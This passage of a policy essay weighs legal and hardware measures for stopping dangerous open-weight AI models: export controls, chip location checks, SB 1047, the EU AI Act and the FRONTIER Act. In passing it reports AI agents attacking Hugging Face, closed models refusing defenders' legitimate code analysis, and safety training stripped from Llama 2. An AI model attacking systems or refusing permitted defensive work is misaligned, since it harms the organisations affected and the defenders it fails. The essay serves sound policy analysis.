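The computing needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. Moonshot AI claims that K3's design improved its "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If that means a developer can reach the same ability with 40% of the computing, the training run in the earlier example would need about 15,000 H100s instead of 38,000. Another improvement of the same size would reduce this to 6,000. These figures rest on one company's estimate of its own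 progress, and a developer trying to lead the field would probably use the saved computing to train a more capable model.

### The American rule that exempted published weights

Governments can also try to control the weights directly through export controls, which require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

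The rule exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. A company that needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer could therefore have published the same weights online without a licence. BIS thought the social and economic benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks," according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal them. Each stronger open model would have freed more closed models from control. If the rule had still been in force when Moonshot published K3, American companies could have exported any closed model weaker than K3 without a licence. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep a scarce ability from rivals, but it doesn't help a government that wants to stop a dangerous ability after it has spread.

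An article in Just Security argued against extending such controls to open models. It warned that partial limits on public information would not fully contain it and could harm innovation and American influence. It preferred assessing each model's risk before release and using that assessment to decide how to release it. American law may also make it hard to require a licence for publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and thinks any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do.

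BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it told its officials not to enforce it and began rescinding it without a replacement ready. Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lawfare describes the letter as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The day after the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a less capable model than Fable that anyone could download.

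### China's draft controls on its own models

China could do more than the United States to stop the publication of a successor to K3, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, many of them related to AI. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the draft uses several technical thresholds for AI models:

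- training with 10^26 operations
- two trillion or more parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings

K3 has enough parameters to meet the second threshold and had ranked fourth on one major index. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, since the commerce ministry said the restrictions would not cover hosted services. The draft could therefore push Chinese developers to host their models instead of publishing the weights, so the power to switch the models off would stay in China.

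Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries still had to settle the final rules. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies already have to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance. It also notes that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical product. If posting weights on a public website counts, the government could refuse to let a company publish them, though this would come too late for K3.

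### Chip exports and rented computing

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips such as the B300 can't be copied, unlike weights, which can be copied for almost nothing. The hardware figures for K3 suggest that the right chokepoints are wherever many chips come together, such as factories, large shipments and data centres.

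The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, but the restrictions have many gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and uses cloud companies to get around the controls. K3 runs on 16 H200 chips, which the Trump administration approved for sale to China in December 2025 in return for a 25% fee.

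On 16 November 2026 BIS posted a new rule to close the rental gap. It requires a licence to export advanced chips or servers to any data centre, anywhere, that may provide computing power to Chinese companies. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face additional requirements. The rule takes effect when the government publishes it in its official journal, and the public then has 60 days to comment. It had not yet been published there when National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) appeared.

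BIS also claims its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, because a ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China covered chips that a Chinese company would use remotely. This surprised many companies, since BIS had said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions of this kind. Companies might challenge the new rule too. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the department's lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that it lacked the authority to license overseas computing.

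Even if the rule works perfectly, it controls who gets the chips, not which models run on them. It may make it much harder for Moonshot to train K3's successor, but it doesn't stop an American or European company from running K3 on its own servers.

### Cloud companies that check their customers

A cloud company is in a good position to stop someone from scaling a model. It already measures how many chips each customer uses, because it has to send a bill, and it can cut off a customer within minutes. An effective system would require it to do the following:

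1. Confirm who the customer is and who ultimately owns it.
2. Add up the computing that related customers rent.
3. Ask about the purpose, or report the customer to an authority, when the total passes a threshold.
4. End the service if the authority orders it to.

The United States proposed part of this under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The proposal would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, but it never became a final rule, and President Trump revoked the order. The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea by requiring chip sellers to find out whom their customers serve, but its purpose is to keep computing power from China.

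The first step is difficult when companies can hide their owners. Fedasiuk suggests this may be one reason BIS singled out Brazil, which has looser rules on disclosing who operates a business. The authority also learns little from the third step about which model a customer runs. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know whether a customer is using them to run K3 or something unrelated. A company that sells access to K3 does know, so an order to stop would be easiest to enforce against hosts like the seven on OpenRouter.

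### Chips that report their location

A data centre can resell its chips, or smugglers can move them to another country. Chips that report their location are meant to reveal this. In one design, a trusted computer sends the chip a message that only that chip can reply to correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Using several trusted computers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

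The method can show that a chip is probably still in Singapore, but not who is using it or for what. It wouldn't have revealed anything wrong with the servers in Thailand, which were where their owner said they were. It would be more useful against smuggling, and it could help inspectors check that chips covered by an agreement between governments had stayed in place.

Location checks are also further from use than the other controls. Barnett and colleagues knew of no working prototype in 2025. That May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification for exported advanced chips. Such a law would be most effective for chips made after it takes effect. Older chips would need new software, and their owners could disconnect them from the internet.

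### Objections to controlling hardware

One objection to these controls is that governments would use them to watch what people do with computers. A hospital that runs K3 on its own server to protect patients' records wouldn't want to explain its work to an official. Supporters can answer that the checks need only cover very large customers. If the threshold were 512 chips, a hospital running one copy of K3 would be far below it.

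The reply works better for training a model than for running one. A developer can't easily divide a training run among unrelated companies, so a high threshold would catch most large runs. But someone who wanted to run a thousand copies of K3 on H100s could split the 32,000 chips among 63 cloud companies and stay below 512 at each. To prevent this, the companies would have to share customer information or the government would have to lower the threshold, and either change would make the system more intrusive.

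It is also too late to control the chips that companies have already sold. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 could run 500 copies of K3. Old chips eventually fail, and they use more electricity than new ones for the same work, so a developer that relied on them would gradually fall behind. That helps slow the training of future models, but it does little to limit the use of K3, which already runs on chips from 2022 and may become obsolete before those chips do.

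The most serious difficulty is that some governments won't cooperate. SGLang includes instructions, not yet fully checked, for running K3 on 32 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which don't depend on American permission. Even friendly governments may resist. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June about the consequences if America could "turn off the switch" overnight. Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter by mid-2026. An order to stop using one of them would disrupt many businesses, and a government whose businesses depended on the model would be reluctant to help enforce the order.

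Supporters of controls reply that China still depends on foreign hardware. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that China's chips are weaker and that its developers depend on foreign cloud companies. According to a more sceptical assessment in Just Security, controls may delay China but probably cannot determine who leads in AI. A delay could still help if developers used it to make their next models safer. Stopping K3 itself would be much harder, because China would have to restrict Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and both governments would have to prevent thousands of private owners from running a file they may already have.

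## Laws that would let a government stop a model

A government that can't keep chips away from everyone who has Kimi K3 could still order them to stop running it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline with a single letter, but only one company had the weights. Lawmakers in California, the European Union and the US Congress have written more general powers to stop a dangerous model. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, whether those powers could stop it depends largely on who would have to obey each law.

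### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown." This meant stopping the training and switching off the model and its modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them.

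For a hosted model, this is roughly what OpenAI built in 2026 with Control Room. The developer of an open-weight model would have needed a switch too, but it would have worked only on the developer's own machines. This limit was sensible because no company can promise to switch off strangers' computers, so a broader duty would have effectively banned publishing the weights of large models. But the limit also put every downloaded copy outside the shutdown duty.

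Developers would still have had some responsibility for those copies. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer remained responsible for any version fine-tuned with less than $10 million of computing. Researchers had removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200, so nearly every dangerous modified version would have counted as the original developer's. The attorney general could have sought fines if the developer had failed to take reasonable care and that failure had caused or materially enabled critical harm. The risk of fines would have given developers a good reason to test a model before publishing it, and might have persuaded some not to publish at all.

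A California State Assembly analysis describes another duty, which would have required companies that run large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources those customers were using to train an advanced model. The duty would have covered only very large customers, and someone who rented a server or two to run a downloaded model would have been far too small to qualify.

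Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected partly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

### The EU's power to withdraw or recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to stop a model. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

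Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Before requesting anything from a provider, the office may begin a "structured dialogue" with it. The office can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The legal article covering these measures requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can demand mitigation, but it doesn't repeat that standard for withdrawal or recall, which only have to be necessary and appropriate.

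The Act lets developers of open-source models skip some of the documentation that other developers must provide, unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 93 has no open-source exemption, and offering a model for free doesn't avoid it either. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the text, includes the definition of making a model available on the market, which covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge."

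It is much less clear what recalling a set of weights would involve. A manufacturer recalling a faulty car seat asks owners to return it or stop using it. An AI developer could publish a similar notice, but it has no list of the people who downloaded its model, and a user who sent back a copy could keep another. Withdrawal is easier because the developer can take down the official files. Both measures are requests to the provider, so a hospital in Lyon that already runs the model on its own server would receive no order.

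### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from training a model or using it internally, not just from releasing it. This matters because OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone develop a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

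An order would go through the following steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on the developer. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
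3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order and a written finding.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.

A company that disobeys would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

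The bill's other duties depend on a developer's size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit, register |
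| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing safety assessments |

The bill licenses only the organisations that assess the very large developers. Large developers do not need anyone to approve a frontier model, but they have to register before they build or operate one, which means filing their names, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a fee.

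Publishing weights counts as deployment under the bill. If a developer has been hosting a model and then releases its weights, it may have to publish a new report with its risk assessments. But it can publish the report and the weights at the same time, so officials might first read about the risks when the public can already download the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives text also partly addresses the problem of marginal risk, where each developer justifies a release by pointing to the previous one. It excludes dangers from information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, unless the other source is itself an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion merely because Kimi K3 gives the same answers. But the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available," and the developer might argue that K3's help already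 is.

If the bill passed, these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Fable. It would also have to give its reasons in writing, which might have been difficult for Fable because several other models could find the same software flaws.

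### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package of AI bills might reach a vote in December.

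Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan released a summary of the new version on 19 November but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

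Trahan's new version would let stricter state laws stand, including licensing laws. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. States could not have cited catastrophic risk to require approval before a model's release, so California, for example, could not have adopted its own licensing law.

A rival bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that gives its weights away may never earn that much from them. The bill also excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, so it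 probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that attack.

### A dangerous flaw found a month after release

Suppose an American company that also does business in Europe publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A month later, researchers connect the model to a new agent program and find that it can break into hospital networks and disable them without human help. Nobody has yet used it to attack a real hospital. The company runs the model for its own customers, Hugging Face hosts the weights, several cloud companies sell access, and thousands of people have saved copies.

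The table applies all three laws to this case, as if SB 1047 and the original FRONTIER Act were in force.

| Who has the model | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must be able to switch off its own copies | Commission can have it withdraw or recall the model | Secretary can stop its release, training and internal use |
| Download site | No shutdown duty | No order under Article 93 unless it is also the provider | Possibly, if it knows of the order and is acting with the developer |
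| Cloud host | Shutdown ability for very large customers only | No order under Article 93 unless it is also the provider | Yes, if it has trained a frontier model itself; otherwise as for a download site |
| Private user | No | No | No, unless the user is acting with the developer |

Officials would first have to hear about the flaw. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline applies to stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. It doesn't seem to cover a newly discovered ability that has hurt nobody. A very large developer's licensed assessor would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the danger was imminent. A smaller developer would have no such assessor, so officials might depend on the researchers to tell them.

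An order from the Secretary binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. American courts use almost the same words in injunctions, mainly to stop a defendant from getting a friend or contractor to do what the court has forbidden. Hugging Face might well be bound if it kept distributing the file from the developer's official page, but a stranger who uploaded a saved copy on their own initiative probably wouldn't be.

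The Secretary can restrict a frontier developer's deployment of "a frontier model," and the bill doesn't appear to require that the developer trained that model. The Secretary could therefore directly order a cloud company that has trained its own frontier model to stop selling access to someone else's. That power wouldn't cover a small hosting company that has never trained a frontier model, unless it was working with the original developer, so customers could move from the large host to the small one.

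The bill has a similar gap for modified copies, because an order doesn't bind a stranger who fine-tunes a saved copy. The order does automatically cover versions that people make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and even new models trained largely on its outputs after the order. This coverage is far broader than SB 1047's and would stop a developer from renaming its model and carrying on.

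Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by letting the government order any host or download site to stop hosting or distributing a model, even if the government doesn't know who developed it. This would probably cut off most casual users. A law could also ban everyone from running the model. Hospitals and large companies would mostly obey, but someone planning to attack hospitals is already willing to break the law, and the government would have to find anyone who disobeyed before it could punish them.

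### Licensing before release

A government can avoid this problem by deciding while the developer still has the only copy. Licensing the publication of weights might work like this:

1. The developer tells an authority that it intends to publish a model above some threshold, and gives the authority's testers access.
2. The testers try to make the model dangerous, including by fine-tuning it and connecting it to better tools.
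3. The authority allows publication, allows only a hosted service, or forbids any release.
4. A developer with permission only to host the model can apply again later with more evidence.

Of the legal measures here, only licensing applies before anyone makes a copy. If the flaw in the hospital case came to light in the second step, the authority could refuse a license, and the developer could keep the weights private. If it came to light a month after publication, officials would have only the partial powers in the table.

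None of the three laws requires such permission. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a process for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The federal government's existing checks are voluntary. President Trump established them by executive order shortly before 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

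In August the administration reportedly decided to exempt open-weight models from these checks. If so, the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because early testing is most valuable for a model that nobody can recall once it is released. The government can still test some open models without the developer's help, as CAISI did with the hosted version of Kimi K3, but it had no power to delay that release.

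### Where to set the threshold

Training compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger and gets worse as methods improve. At the rate of improvement Moonshot claims, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about one-sixth as many in two years, so a fixed threshold would not cover some models as capable as those it was written to cover.

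The U.S. House bill would make this harder to fix. It would require officials to review the threshold every two years and consider improvements in efficiency, but they could only raise it. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it. Obernolte and Trahan may have wanted to protect small companies from expanding regulation, but the danger from small models is likely to grow.

Thresholds based on spending have a different weakness. At the rental prices in the Kimi K3 example, 10^26 operations cost about $162 million. A company could train a frontier model for that and spend far less than the $1 billion at which it would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against the company, but would know less about its model.

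SB 1047 set a clear threshold of $10 million of computing for people who modify a model. The FRONTIER Act instead counts the computing for the original training along with any later training, and it is unclear whether a student who fine-tunes a very large open model would become a frontier developer. If so, the student would have to publish reports and could receive an emergency order. If not, a well-funded company could turn somebody else's weights into a dangerous model without taking on these duties.

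A licensing authority could instead test what each model can do. This would catch small but dangerous models and let large harmless ones through, but the authority would need a quick way to choose which of the thousands of new models to test. It could test only those above a low computing threshold, then use the results to decide which ones need a licence.

### Who should judge

The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. A single official can act quickly in an emergency, and voters can hold an elected government accountable for the decision. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, and its decisions about AI can be worth billions to particular companies. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked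 to the Secretary's family had influenced his handling of an Nvidia customer. The department said it had followed proper procedure. Even if the inquiry finds nothing wrong, it shows why people would not trust such an official with sole power to stop a model.

The outside assessors would have their own conflict of interest, because the companies they assess would choose and pay them. To counter this, the bill would require assessors to show that they are independent of the industry. They would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer. But the bill would also protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, Congress's own auditors would report each year on how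 independent the assessors are.

Existing tests can't show that a system is safe, as Krueger observed, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. A developer that must prove its model is safe may never get a licence. If the authority must instead prove that the model is dangerous, it will sometimes approve one whose dangers nobody has discovered yet, and it can't correct that mistake once the model is published.

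### Foreign developers

An American licensing law would do little to stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model in China. The FRONTIER Act covers companies in "interstate or foreign commerce," which may include a Chinese developer with American customers. But US officials could collect penalties only from assets within their reach, and Moonshot could host the model on a Chinese website. The Commission faces a similar difficulty in getting a Chinese company to recall a model. China could use the export controls it proposed in October to refuse permission.

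Critics of licensing conclude that it would handicap careful countries without removing the danger. This argument is persuasive once an equivalent foreign model exists, but less so for the most capable models. A licence that stopped an American company from publishing such a model would probably keep its abilities out of circulation for four to seven months, given how far open-weight models currently lag behind. The United States could use that time to repair software or negotiate with foreign governments. If it did neither, it would have given up the benefits of its own open models for little in return.

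### Objections from supporters of open weights

People who agree with the technology companies' open letter of July 2026 fear that licensing would push developers and users towards Chinese models, which are already popular. They also expect the paperwork to favour rich companies over universities and start-ups. A well-designed threshold could exempt most small developers, but losing users to Chinese models is a real drawback, and the loss would grow if a licence took many months to get.

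Anthropic's warning that no single government can control published abilities applies to any dangerous open-weight model, not just Chinese ones trained on Claude's answers. The company makes its money from closed models, so rules against open ones would help its business. But the compulsory waiting period that Amodei recommends for new models would burden Anthropic too, so it is harder to dismiss the company's position as an attack on competitors.

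Defenders have a more practical reason to want open models. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused to help, so it used open-weight ones. Investigators have to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, and a safety filter can easily mistake this for an attempt to write such code. Hugging Face also didn't yet know who had attacked it, and sending its records to OpenAI's hosted models would have given the evidence to the company whose agents were responsible.

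Closed developers can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. That doesn't help a small company that hasn't applied before it discovers a break-in. A better reply is that Hugging Face needed a capable open model, but not necessarily the most capable one on the day of its release. If a government blocked one dangerous model, investigators could still use all the existing ones. This reply is weaker if attackers get much better models while defenders have only old ones.

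Some opponents worry more about power than about security. If only a few companies may run advanced AI and one official can stop any of them, a government could punish a company it dislikes, or keep the best systems for its police and army. Their concern resembles Altman's 2015 argument that many AIs are safer than one. The sudden order against Fable, which Anthropic thought was a mistake, shows the fear is reasonable.

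The FRONTIER Act has several protections against such abuse. Congress receives every order within three days. Final orders also expire, the Secretary must publish them, and a federal court can overturn them. The protections are weaker for provisional orders. Unless a company claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, it generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, which could take 45 days. That delay could be very damaging to a company about to launch a product or raise money, even if the company was right all along.

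A law could let a government forbid the publication of a model's weights without letting it decide who may use a hosted model. The government could license the release of weights and require companies to serve all lawful customers on equal terms. This would limit favouritism, but it wouldn't help people who distrust the companies themselves.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially hostile to laws that require people to get permission before publishing. Vagle considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech. The closest comparison is computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't enforce its existing licensing rules for publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew that ruling to reconsider it, but never issued a final one because the government relaxed its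 rules. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at what it expressed.

Weights seem closer to the DVD program. People write source code partly for other people to read. Weights are produced by a training algorithm, and no one can read them to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers study weights and publish what they find, so a ban would interfere with scientific communication as well as with running the model.

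If courts treat weights as speech, a licensing law might still survive with enough safeguards. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before release only if the censor had the burden of proof, decided quickly and went promptly to court. A licensing authority for weights could follow similar rules, with a fixed deadline after which the developer may publish. The FRONTIER Act's restriction on court challenges could be a problem, because up to 45 days without ordinary judicial review may be too long for an order that stops publication.

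### A high bar for blocking a release

One compromise would let the government block the publication of weights, but only on strong evidence. The FRONTIER Act's standard for acceptable risk suggests how to set the bar, since it compares a model's expected benefits with the probability and size of the harm. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing the weights beyond what a hosted service would provide, *H* the damage from a catastrophe, and *p* the probability that publication leads to one. Blocking the release is worthwhile if

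*p* × *H* > *B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ *H*

If publishing a model would bring $2 billion in extra benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the authority should block the release whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. If the authority first had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would have to allow releases with an expected harm of up to $50 billion, 25 times the benefit.

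It makes more sense to require strong evidence of what a model can do than of what its users will do. A law could require the authority to show, in tests that others can repeat, that the model can disable a hospital network after a realistic amount of further training. The authority wouldn't have to prove that anyone is likely to do it. This would give developers some protection against officials who act on vague fears, but it wouldn't stop a model whose dangers the tests missed.

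### A safe harbour for scheduled releases

Another compromise offers developers a safe harbour. A developer would host the model for a set period, let government testers and defenders examine it, and then publish the weights on a date announced in advance. A developer that did this honestly would not be legally liable for what strangers later did with the model. Developers would have valued this under SB 1047, which made them responsible for most modified copies.

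The hosted period would cost users less than an outright delay. Suppose open weights would bring $1 billion in benefits each month and a hosted version would provide three-quarters of that. Three months of hosting would then cost $750 million in lost benefits, while a three-month delay would cost $3 billion. If the model has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 billion in damage, and the hosted trial would catch 60% of such flaws, the trial would prevent $1.2 billion in expected damage, more than it would cost. With a 1% chance of such a flaw, it would prevent only $600 million, and immediate publication would be slightly better.

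The two compromises are compatible if the developer can publish on the announced date unless the authority first produces strong evidence against it. Developers would know when they could publish, and officials couldn't keep postponing the decision. The authority would need enough skilled testers to finish on time, because a missed deadline would have the same result as an approval. If somebody discovered a flaw the day after publication, the safe harbour would protect the developer from lawsuits, but the government would still have only the same limited orders as before.
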